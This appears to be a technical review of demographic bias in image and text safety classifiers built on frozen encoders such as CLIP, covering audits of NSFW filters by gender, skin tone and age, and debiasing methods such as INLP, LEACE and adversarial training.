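| Safety checker on CLIP | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |
| Network without CLIP | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |

On GCC, LAION's classifier head flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men, a difference of 17.9 percentage points. (The published rates imply about 795 flagged pictures, not the 834 reported, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.) With the safety checker, the difference between women and men was 1.4 percentage points on GCC and almost zero on MSCOCO.

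As a control, they ran the filters on 11,685 photographs without people. LAION's head flagged one of them, the network without CLIP flagged 10, and the safety checker flagged 131. (The rate printed for the network, 0.397%, must be a mistake, since 10 of 11,685 is 0.09%.) LAION's head therefore makes nearly all its mistakes on pictures of people. The safety checker flags pictures without people almost as often as it flags pictures from MSCOCO, so many of its errors may have nothing to do with who is in the picture. For example, it flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts as sexual content.

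When a developer cleans a dataset with such a filter, these errors change who appears in it. The GCC sample has 1.75 pictures of men for every picture of a woman. Removing everything that LAION's head flagged would raise that ratio to about 2.14. NVIDIA's lower default threshold would remove at least as many pictures.

### Encoder or head?

LAION's head and the safety checker use the same type of frozen encoder, yet the gender gap on GCC is more than 12 times as large for LAION's head, so the encoder alone doesn't determine the gap. If both filters use the same copy of CLIP, the embeddings of the two groups' harmless pictures are equally far apart in both, and the difference has to come from how the filters use the embeddings and where they set their thresholds.

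Thresholds probably can't explain it. If each group's scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the rates on GCC imply that the average scores for women and men differ by 1.58 standard deviations for LAION's head, 0.62 for the network without CLIP and 0.14 for the safety checker. If each filter's threshold flagged 0.66% of men, the filters would then flag about 18.5%, 3.2% and 1.0% of women. Real scores may not be normally distributed, but the distributions would have to be very unusual to reverse that order.

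The safety checker's small gap is also evidence about CLIP. If CLIP placed harmless pictures of women much closer to sexual concepts than it placed harmless pictures of men, the checker should flag women much more often than men. But the concepts on the checker's list, which its developers haven't revealed, may happen to avoid the worst associations. The errors on food could also hide part of a real gap on MSCOCO, where the checker flags few pictures of anyone.

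CLIP still makes the larger gap possible, because LAION's head can penalise women only if it can detect something in the embedding that distinguishes them, such as facial features. It would learn to penalise them if most of the explicit pictures in its training data showed women and most of the harmless ones didn't. Those pictures came from LAION-5B, which was also used to train Stable Diffusion. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion models gave some male nudes female anatomy but never gave female nudes male anatomy, and suggests that the training data contained more female than male nudity. A head trained on a sample from the same collection could easily have learned to treat femininity as a sign of explicit content.

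This would make LAION's head an instance of case A in the two-coordinate example, in which the encoder separates the groups and the head learns from its training data to penalise one of them. But besides their training, the two filters differ in architecture and may differ in how they define unsafe content. LAION's head has three layers, so it can combine features in ways that a comparison with concepts cannot. Confirming the explanation would require retraining LAION's head on frozen CLIP with equal numbers of women and men in both the explicit and the harmless pictures.

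The network without CLIP flagged women almost six times as often as men on GCC, so a filter can have a large relative gap without CLIP. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three other filters that don't use CLIP on 3,173 artistic nudes from WikiArt, which the study treated as safe. Two had smaller gaps. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of female and 5.5% of male nudes, and a detector from the dating company Bumble flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. The third, OpenNSFW2, flagged 35.0% of female and 35.7% of male nudes.

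### Faces, clothes and settings

Pictures of women may also differ from pictures of men in clothing, pose and setting. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) warns that such incidental features distort measurements of gender bias. In the audit, the gap for LAION's head fell from 17.9 points on GCC to 4.3 on MSCOCO with the same encoder, head and threshold. Leu and colleagues note that GCC was collected more loosely and may contain more pictures that resemble explicit ones. Some of the 18.5% may therefore be suggestive pictures that a strict operator would want to remove.

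However, they also found evidence that LAION's head reacts to women's faces. They used RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records how the score changes. In almost every wrongly flagged picture, the face had the most influence. In one picture of a woman beside a man with much more exposed skin, the woman's face had the most influence. The filters flagged few men, and many of those looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. These observations come from inspecting examples by eye, so they don't show how much of the 17.9 points faces account for.

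A gender gap in how often a filter blocks pictures can reverse when the prompts describe the same scenes. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, generated 40,904 pictures and applied a sexual-content filter set to block the 5% with the highest scores. For prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "a doctor sits in an office", the filter would block 4.8% of the pictures showing only feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of those showing only masculine-presenting people. For prompts that differed only in the word "female" or "male", it would block 1.2% of the pictures for the "female" prompts and 2.4% for the "male" prompts.

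The prompts in the first comparison left the setting and clothing to the image generator, while those in the second at least specified the same occupation and place for women and men. The block rates aren't false positive rates, because nobody labelled the blocked pictures. The 5% cutoff corresponded to a score of only about 0.09, so a more usual threshold such as 0.5 would block far fewer pictures and might give a different gap between women and men.

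The best-known test of commercial filters is The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), for which the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photographs through image services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's service gave a picture of two women in underwear a "raciness" score of 96%, and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture demonstrating a breast examination as sexually explicit, with 82% confidence.

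Mauro then posed for photos, which the same service scored. His score was below 22% with a bare chest, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when someone held the bra next to him. The person stayed the same, so the bra must have caused most of the increase. A filter that reacts to bras will flag women more often even if it can't recognise gender.

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's initial results did not suggest a disproportionately high false positive rate for women. The journalists published striking examples rather than error rates, so both accounts could be accurate. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suspected that the bias came from the labels, which she thought probably came from straight men who might see a man exercising as fit but a woman exercising as racy. The journalists didn't report whether any of the services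 used a pretrained encoder, so it is unclear from their results whether any bias came from the labels or from an encoder.

### Skin tone

Leu and colleagues found that all three filters flagged lighter skin more often than darker skin on both sets of photographs, the opposite of what many people would expect.

| Filter | GCC: lighter skin | GCC: darker skin | MSCOCO: lighter skin | MSCOCO: darker skin |
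|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's head on CLIP | 8.35% | 1.91% | 2.35% | 1.18% |
| Safety checker on CLIP | 5.19% | 1.62% | 1.59% | 0.74% |
| Network without CLIP | 0.73% | 0.10% | 0.49% | 0.22% |

They advise caution because pictures of people with lighter skin outnumber those of people with darker skin by about eight to one. The GCC sample has only 1,048 pictures of people with darker skin, of which the three filters flagged 20, 17 and 1. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the largest gap. With 20 flags in 1,048 pictures, the underlying rate for LAION's head is probably between 1.2% and 2.9%, far below 8.35%.

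A more serious concern is that the audit doesn't break down the results by gender and skin tone together. If the pictures of lighter-skinned people include a larger share of women, the gender gap will also produce a gap in skin tone. For LAION's head, this could explain the whole difference on GCC only if women made up about 43% of the lighter-skinned pictures and 7% of the darker-skinned ones, which seems unlikely. For the safety checker, it can't be the whole explanation, because even comparing only women with only men on GCC gives a gap of 1.4 points, and the gap between skin tones is 3.6 points.

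Something else must contribute, such as the clothing and settings in the pictures or an association between lighter skin and sexual content. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* offers some support for the association, because the explicit pictures that Stable Diffusion models produced mostly showed white or Asian people, although the prompts didn't mention race. If CLIP and LAION's head were trained on similar explicit pictures, both could have learned to link lighter skin with nudity. Neither study tested this by changing only the skin tone in a picture.

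A filter with a lower false positive rate for darker skin may still serve people with darker skin worse. If it learned to recognise explicit content mostly from pictures of lighter-skinned people, it may also miss explicit pictures of darker-skinned people more often. It could then remove non-consensual sexual images of white women more reliably than those of Black women. The audit can't detect this because it has no false negative rates.

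Leu and colleagues say they left these rates out because annotated explicit images were lacking and because downloading and keeping such images would raise ethical problems. Doing so carries considerable risk. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after researchers found thousands of instances of suspected child sexual abuse material in it. Riccio and colleagues tested detection on 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit, and the three filters without CLIP caught between 72% and 96% of them, but the study did not break down the misses by gender or skin tone.

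### Age

The GCC annotations also include perceived age, with 745 pictures of children.

| Filter | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's head on CLIP | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0.00% |
| Safety checker on CLIP | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |
| Network without CLIP | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0.00% |

The paper's text doesn't match these figures. According to the text, children had the highest rate for LAION's head and the network without CLIP, and young people had the highest rate for the safety checker. In the table, young people had the highest rate for LAION's head, and children had the highest rate for the safety checker. According to the conclusion, children had at least the second-highest rate for every filter, but in the table they rank third for LAION's head.

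In either version, at least one CLIP filter flagged children at a high rate. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes, so exposed skin is a likely reason. If the table is right, CLIP's embeddings don't make this mistake inevitable, because LAION's head used the same type of encoder and flagged only about one child in 80.

### What CLIP associates with different groups

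Other researchers have tested CLIP without a safety classifier. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports OpenAI's own audit of ViT-L/14, the same type of encoder as in the two filters. The researchers gave CLIP 10,000 photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race and gender, and had it choose the best label for each. The options were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels (such as "thief") and four animal labels.

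CLIP assigned an animal label to 14.4% of Black faces and to less than 8% of faces in every other racial group. It assigned a crime label to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces. By race, crime labels were most common for white faces (24.9%) and Indian faces (24.4%), followed by Middle Eastern (19.7%) and Black faces (16.4%).

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, found a different racial pattern in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION's data. They used 597 standardised portraits of people in the same grey T-shirt. The large encoders labelled 77% of Black and 71% of Latino faces "criminal", compared with 61% of white and 28% of Asian faces.

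The studies differ in their encoders, photographs and candidate labels. Birhane and colleagues used "human being" and seven offensive labels, so every face that wasn't labeled "human being" received an offensive label. The high percentages therefore don't mean that CLIP would label most faces criminal if other descriptions were available.

CLIP's classifications depend heavily on the list of labels it is given. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child", the share of people aged 10 to 19 who were given a crime or animal label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Riccio and colleagues found a similar effect with nudity when they classified each picture by whether its CLIP embedding was closer to phrases such as "porn" or to phrases such as "fine art nudity". Their classifier flagged 2.1% of the WikiArt nudes, compared with 7.4% to 35.8% for the three filters without CLIP, but it missed 17.2%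 of the pornography.

Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares pictures only with forbidden concepts, so it can't detect that a picture of a baby in a nappy matches "baby" better than "nude". This may be why it flags so many pictures of children. A developer could test this explanation by adding harmless concepts to the comparison and leaving the encoder unchanged.

The association most relevant to the gender gap is between women and sex. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested nine CLIP models with the same formula as SEAT, the association test for sentence encoders. It compared 20 pictures of women with 20 of men in each of three professions, excluding sexually suggestive pictures. A positive score means the women's pictures lie relatively closer to phrases such as "person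 to kiss" and the men's to the name of the profession. ViT-L/14 scored 1.11 for medicine and 0.68 for business, both statistically significant, and −0.07 for science.

These scores don't necessarily mean that CLIP places women close to sexual content. Suppose pictures of female and male doctors both have an average similarity of 0.18 to the sexual phrases, but the women's similarity to "doctor" is 0.24 and the men's is 0.27. Subtracting the second similarity from the first gives −0.06 for women and −0.09 for men, so women score as more strongly associated with sex, even though the only difference is that CLIP associates them less strongly with "doctor". This is plausible, since Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP attached the labels "doctor" and "executive" to male members of the US Congress more often than to female ones.

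A safety checker that measures only similarity to sexual concepts would be unaffected by this kind of bias, so Wolfe and colleagues' result is compatible with the checker's small gender gap. The result may be more relevant to LAION's head, which can use any difference between pictures of women and men, but a difference relative to professions isn't evidence that the head uses it.

Wolfe and colleagues also compared photographs of the same ten white women in a black shirt and in a bra. In several models, the photographs with the shirt were closer to phrases such as "angry person", and those with the bra were closer to the same phrases without the emotion. For ViT-L/14, this effect was small and not significant for anger and sadness, and it was reversed for happiness. The finding therefore doesn't help explain errors in the two filters that use this encoder, though it may be true of CLIP models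 in general.

*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a broader audit, covering 374 words and four CLIP-type models. The word "terrorist", for example, mostly retrieved pictures of Middle Eastern men. The researchers found the same stereotypes in a large dataset used to train such models, which suggests that the associations come from the training data. Associations with crime or terrorism could affect a filter for violent or extremist images, but they are unlikely to explain errors in a nudity filter.

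None of these audits of CLIP's associations measured a safety classifier's errors. A researcher could test the link by training the same head on the same labelled pictures with several encoders, then checking whether the encoders with stronger associations produce larger gaps in error rates between groups.

### Encoder size, data and debiasing

Such an experiment would need encoders with different biases. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared six encoders that differ in size (ViT-B/32 or the larger ViT-L/14), number of training pairs (400 million or 2 billion) and the source of those pairs (OpenAI or LAION). They tested them on FairFace and on PATA, a set of photographs that also show people's surroundings.

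Their measure, max skew, is the relative difference between two groups' rates. If CLIP labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. The table gives the results for crime labels. The figures for race are averages over all pairs of groups.

| Encoder and training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenAI 400M | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
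| Large, OpenAI 400M | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| Small, LAION 400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Small, LAION 2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| Large, LAION 400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| Large, LAION 2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The paper's abstract says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's improves gender fairness, but a later section says it worsens gender bias. For the large encoder, the table supports the later section, since the skew rises from 0.23 to 2.18 on FairFace and from 0.20 to 3.10 on PATA. For the small encoder, the results from the two sets of photographs conflict. The paper also says that the large encoder trained on 2 billion pairs mislabels people as criminals most often, but its table gives a rate of 3% on FairFace, which is tied for the lowest.

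Only some of the patterns hold on both sets of photographs, FairFace and PATA. When trained on LAION's data, the larger encoder always has more racial skew than the smaller one. When trained on OpenAI's data, the larger encoder has less gender skew, but it has more racial skew on FairFace and less on PATA. Increasing LAION's data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raises the large encoder's racial skew on both sets. Birhane and colleagues similarly found that the same increase made their large encoders 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, while in the small encoders these probabilities fell by 20% and 47%.

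The data source seems to have the largest effect on gender, but this depends on measuring the skew as a ratio. The large encoder labelled 13% of FairFace portraits as criminal when trained on OpenAI's data and 3% when trained on LAION's. If the gender skews of 0.23 and 2.18 refer to these overall rates, the gap between men and women is about 3 percentage points in both cases, and the ratio for LAION's data is large mostly because that encoder rarely uses the crime labels. Each row of the table also describes a single trained encoder, so it isn't clear how much the figures would change with retraining.

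*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data* (2025) likewise attributes bias in such encoders mainly to their data. This matters to people building classifiers because "ViT-L/14" refers only to an architecture, so two encoders with that name can have been trained on different images and learned different associations.

Al Sahili and colleagues also tested three debiasing methods. Bias Prompts removes the directions for gender or race from the embeddings of the labels. Prompt Array adds a few learned tokens to each label, trained so that a second model can't predict the group from the similarity scores. SANER adds a small layer that makes neutral descriptions such as "person" equally close to their male and female versions.

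Bias Prompts gave erratic results on FairFace. For the small OpenAI encoder, it reduced the gender skew in crime labels from 1.19 to 0.11 but raised the racial skew from 1.81 to 2.95. For the large encoder, it raised the gender skew from 0.23 to 1.09 and lowered the racial skew from 5.28 to 0.98. It also increased the share of portraits given crime labels from 13% to 30%. Hamidieh and colleagues similarly found that debiasing a CLIP model for gender can increase its racial bias.

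All three methods change only the text side of the encoder. They could alter the stored concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety checker, but LAION's head never uses a text embedding, so they would not affect LAION's filter, which has by far the larger gender gap.

### Newer classifiers and cultural differences

Some newer image classifiers use other encoders. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes one from Freepik, a fine-tuned version of the image encoder EVA. It learned to distinguish four levels of explicitness by training on 100,000 images with synthetic labels. If the labeling process rated images of women as more explicit than comparable images of men, the classifier could have learned to do the same.

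The study uses this classifier to measure sexual content in generated images and does not compare its errors across groups. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) also uses an NSFW detector to compare generated images by gender and race, while acknowledging that such detectors may flag women more often. If the detector is biased, researchers will attribute some of its bias to the image generator. *Bias at the End of the Score* also measures how much of the visible person, excluding the face, is bare skin, and this measure is less exposed to the problem. Auditors could use it to compare how filters treat women and men who show equal amounts of skin.

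There is less evidence about cultural bias. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 17 of 150 pictures generated for prompts about women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. Many of the pictures it let through were highly sexualised, so the blocked ones may well have been explicit. If so, the filter was right to block them, and the image generator was at fault.

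*Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) found significant weaknesses in 21 models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a user's beachwear is suitable for sightseeing in a country with strict norms of dress. These models have to apply local norms to pictures, as a moderation filter would, but the study evaluated their advice rather than decisions to block content. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) covers safety judgements directly, but for image generators' prompts rather than photographs. It compares an AI judge instructed to use only general knowledge with one instructed to act as an anthropologist of a particular region, who would recognise local hate codes and taboos. A frozen CLIP filter can't take such instructions, so its builder would have to supply local norms through the labelled pictures or the list of concepts.

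## Attempts to remove bias from the encoder

The debiasing methods in *Data Matters Most* change only CLIP's text embeddings, but other methods change the embeddings that the classifier's head receives. Some edit each embedding before it reaches the head, without changing the encoder's weights. Others train the encoder further, with a penalty for using information about a group.

### Subtracting directions

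The simplest edits find the directions in which two groups' embeddings differ and remove them from every embedding. Bolukbasi and others did this for single words in 2016, finding the directions by subtracting one word vector from another, such as "she" from "he". SentDebias removes such directions from sentence embeddings, but it barely changed the disparities when Steed and colleagues tried it.

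The person who picks the word pairs may overlook many of the ways in which an encoder represents gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from labelled examples. It trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict the group, then removes the component of every embedding that lies along w:

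x ← x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

That classifier no longer works, but another may still succeed using other directions. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the removal until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender information from GloVe vectors for the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she". At first, a linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly. Removing ten directions chosen by hand lowered its accuracy only to 80.7%, while removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%. After 35 rounds of removing learned directions, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance.

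Each round of INLP deletes a dimension that may have held useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, gave about the same protection as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining relations between words less.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than by ignoring the embedding if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding. With the usual (convex) training losses, its average loss for the group can't be lower than the loss at that average output. If these averages are equal across groups, the classifier therefore does no better than if it gave everyone the same answer.

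Of all the linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the embeddings least, as measured by mean squared distance. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

Here δ is the difference between the groups' average embeddings, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the embeddings vary. The fraction measures how far x lies towards one group, giving less weight to directions in which embeddings vary a lot. The formula multiplies δ by this fraction and subtracts the result. When the researchers erased information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

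The guarantee covers only average scores on the data the builder used to compute the formula. It does not cover the share of posts that score above a threshold. Two groups with the same overall average can still have different averages among harmless posts, which matter most for false positives.

One test used frozen BERT embeddings of biographies to predict people's professions, and measured the typical gap between women and men in the share of correct predictions for a profession. Editing the embeddings with LEACE reduced the gap from 19.8 points to 8.4 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the head to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 15.8 points. That figure is more relevant to safety filters, because their builders would normally train the head after the edit.

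Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP on the same task and reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 9.5, though accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They fitted each gender classifier to biographies from a single profession, which removes gender differences within professions instead of across the whole dataset.

### When the training data link a group with harm

Whether an eraser works within classes or across them matters when one group's posts in the training data are more often harmful. In case A of the two-coordinate example, the fair encoder places harmless posts around (0, 0) in standard English and (0, 2) in dialect, and harmful posts around (4, 0) and (4, 2). A head with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 2 makes equally few mistakes in both groups.

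Suppose the collectors found most of the dialect posts by searching for offensive words, so that 60% of the dialect posts are harmful but only 20% of the standard ones. The average standard post then lies at (0.8, 0) and the average dialect post at (2.4, 2). Linear erasure removes the difference between these averages, (1.6, 2). Only the combination z₁ − 0.8z₂ survives, so every linear head has to use it.

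| | Standard, before | Dialect, before | Standard, after | Dialect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmful posts missed | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 37.7% |

The erasure met its guarantee, but the filter, which had been fair, then missed more than a third of the abuse in dialect. A larger share of the dialect posts were harmful, so the erasure had to lower the scores of dialect posts to give both groups the same average.

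He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If group and label are associated, no edit can equalise the groups' averages both overall and within each class, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task. When harmful and harmless posts are equally far apart in both groups, the erasure shifts one group's scores relative to the other's by

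shift = −(difference in base rates) × (distance between harmful and harmless scores)

In the example, this is −(0.6 − 0.2) × 4 = −1.6.

He et al. observed the effect in chest X-rays. They used a linear head to detect collapsed lungs and tried to erase information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the head's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one. A variant that erases differences only within each diagnosis kept the AUC at 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was about as easy to detect after either method.

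For a safety filter, the variant would need examples labelled for both group and harm. It would also inherit any bias in the harm labels. If annotators had labelled many harmless dialect posts as harmful, the differences within each class would be wrong too.

In an experiment that more closely resembles a safety filter, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones, using features from DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis. They varied how many of the happy tweets were in African American English while keeping the total number of tweets equal across dialects and across sentiments. They then used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to edit the classifier's hidden layer and retrained the last layer. The gap is the difference between dialects in the share of correct predictions within a class.

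| AAE share of happy tweets | Accuracy | Accuracy with INLP | Gap | Gap with INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 19 points | 16 points |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 29 | 22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 38 | 24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 45 | 15 |

INLP removed most of the gap that came from the skewed mix of tweets, but it hardly reduced the 19-point gap found with balanced data. Balancing the tweets without erasure left a gap close to the 15 points that INLP left on the most skewed data, and accuracy was 9 points higher. A builder who can balance the data may therefore gain little from this kind of erasure.

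### What a non-linear head can recover

A classifier can sometimes distinguish two groups even when their averages are equal. Suppose that half of group A's posts have a coordinate of −1 and half have 1, while all of group B's posts have 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from the coordinate, but a classifier that squares it separates the groups perfectly.

Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that projection hides gender bias in word vectors instead of removing it, because words with the same stereotype stay close together afterward. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated this check after INLP by counting how many of a profession's 100 nearest words had originally leaned male or female. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A small neural network could still separate male-leaning from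 female-leaning words with 85.0% accuracy, although a kernel classifier, which is also non-linear, did no better than chance.

He and colleagues found the same weakness in image encoders. They applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity faces from four frozen encoders, including CLIP, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. An auditor who used only a linear probe would therefore wrongly conclude that the attribute was gone. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, the linear probe's AUC is exactly 0.5 by construction, so that result isn't evidence that the erasure worked.

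A linear head on a frozen encoder can't use the group information that remains in this way, but a head with several layers, such as LAION's, might. Fine-tuning can also change the layers before the edit so that they encode the group in directions the edit doesn't affect. This may be one reason SentDebias had so little effect on classifiers that researchers fine-tuned afterwards.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP to non-linear probes. If f(x) is the probe's log-odds that x belongs to a group, each step moves x towards the surface where the probe can't decide:

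x ← x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

For a linear probe, this is the INLP step. For a neural network, the gradient ∇f(x) varies between embeddings, so the method moves them in different directions. But a method that works against one kind of probe may not work against others. *LEACE* reports that earlier non-linear erasers built for one kernel worked poorly against others. It conjectures that no practical method can protect an embedding against every non-linear classifier without damaging it, unless the builder knows in detail how the data were generated.

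### Debiasing during training

A builder can penalise bias while the encoder is being trained, instead of editing its finished embeddings. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the reduction in bias lasts when someone else reuses the encoder. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a penalty for bias, replaced the head with a new one with random weights, and fine-tuned the encoder and new head on another dataset without the penalty. Steed and colleagues cited this experiment as a contrast to their own result with SentDebias.

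They tried two penalties. Explanation regularisation discourages the classifier from relying on listed words, such as "Muslim" or words frequent in AAE tweets:

loss = L_harm + α Σ φ(w, x)²

L_harm is the ordinary error on the harm labels, φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction when word w is deleted from text x, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Adversarial training adds a second head, the adversary, which tries to predict the group from the embedding. The adversary learns to make its own error, L_group, as small as possible, while the encoder and the main head minimise

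L_harm − λ L_group

The encoder is therefore trained to make the adversary fail. The formula printed in the paper is probably a misprint, because it has a plus sign and an adversary that maximises its own error, which would train the adversary to fail. An adversary's failure can also give false reassurance. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg in which a new classifier of the same design could often still extract the group afterwards.

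For hate speech, Jin and colleagues used posts from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They measured false positives on 25,000 New York Times sentences that mention groups but contain no hate. They also used artificial sentences with identity terms, and summed the absolute difference between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate.

| Final dataset | Training | F1 | Summed gap, artificial sentences | False positives, news sentences |
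|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Ordinary | 49.6 | 20.0 | 27.9% |
| Gab | Stormfront first, no penalty | 47.8 | 14.0 | 33.3% |
| Gab | Stormfront first, with penalty | 49.9 | 12.2 | 24.7% |
| Gab | Penalty on Gab itself | 43.4 | 4.2 | 18.8% |
| Stormfront | Ordinary | 53.7 | 11.5 | 26.9% |
| Stormfront | Gab first, no penalty | 55.8 | 8.3 | 23.0% |
| Stormfront | Gab first, with penalty | 56.4 | 6.9 | 18.8% |
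| Stormfront | Penalty on Stormfront itself | 51.5 | 3.8 | 16.3% |

The debiased encoders led to fairer classifiers without lowering F1. But most of the improvement on the artificial sentences (77% for Gab and 70% for Stormfront) also appeared when the first round of training had no penalty, so training on a second hate speech dataset seems to have helped by itself. The false positive rates on news sentences had standard deviations of up to about 11 points between runs, so the smaller differences in those rates are uncertain. Applying the penalty directly to the final dataset reduced bias far more, but lowered F1.

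### Results for African American English

Jin and colleagues debiased RoBERTa for dialect on the Founta collection, then fine-tuned it on the Davidson collection. They tested the classifiers on BROD, a corpus of AAE tweets from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, and treated every tweet in it as harmless.

| Training before the Davidson collection | Accuracy on Davidson | Accuracy on AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|
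| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Founta, no penalty | 91.3% | 79.0% |
| Founta, adversarial penalty | 91.2% | 81.2% |
| Founta, adversarial penalty, encoder then frozen | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Founta and Stormfront, no penalty | 91.6% | 81.1% |

The classifier wrongly flagged 18.8% of AAE tweets with the debiased encoder, down from 21.2%. Applying the adversarial penalty directly on the Davidson collection instead slightly lowered accuracy on AAE tweets, to 77.5%, so debiasing the encoder beforehand worked better in this case.

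The last row makes it doubtful that the penalty caused the improvement. An encoder first trained on both Founta and Stormfront, without any attempt to debias it, did almost as well. The test also has no tweets in standard English for comparison, so a classifier that had become more lenient towards everyone would show the same improvement even if the disparity hadn't changed. Some tweets in the corpus are presumably abusive, so a few of the "errors" may be correct.

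### Freezing the debiased encoder

In the AAE experiment, freezing the debiased encoder's weights lowered accuracy on harmless tweets from 81.2% to 64.8%, so the classifier flagged 35.2% of them. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder has less expressive power, which makes the classifier rely on simple but misleading cues. A milder restriction, which only discouraged changes to the weights, gave 80.0% accuracy.

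The frozen classifier was also much less accurate at its main task (83.3% instead of 91.2%), so it may have flagged more harmless tweets of every kind. Case B of the two-coordinate example suggests another possible explanation. There, the encoder places harmless dialect posts too close to harmful ones, and a head can correct this only if the embedding also contains information about the dialect. Adversarial training is meant to remove that information, and a head on a frozen encoder can't recover it.

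For hate speech, freezing the encoder raised the false positive rate on news sentences from 18.8% to 35.4% for Stormfront, but lowered it from 24.7% to 15.6% for Gab. F1 fell in both cases. A vendor therefore can't assume that an encoder debiased on one dataset will make a frozen filter fairer on another.

Deleting information before fine-tuning also backfired in one case. When Jin and colleagues set RoBERTa's word vectors for frequent AAE words to zero and then fine-tuned it on the Davidson collection, accuracy on harmless AAE tweets fell from 78.8% to 62.4%. With the same deletion in an encoder already trained on Founta, accuracy was 81.0%.

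### Why these results look better than those for projection

Jin and colleagues' penalties worked better than SentDebias had in trials, partly because they targeted something more relevant. SentDebias removes a general difference between, say, sentences about women and sentences about men, whereas explanation regularisation weakens the link between an identity term and a prediction of hate, the link that causes false positives in a hate speech classifier.

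The change may also be harder to undo than projection. Jin and colleagues tracked how much the group terms influenced the prediction during the second round of fine-tuning. With a debiased encoder, this influence started low and stayed low, and the gradients that could have raised it were also small. Projection removes a direction but does nothing to change how the encoder treats the terms in later training.

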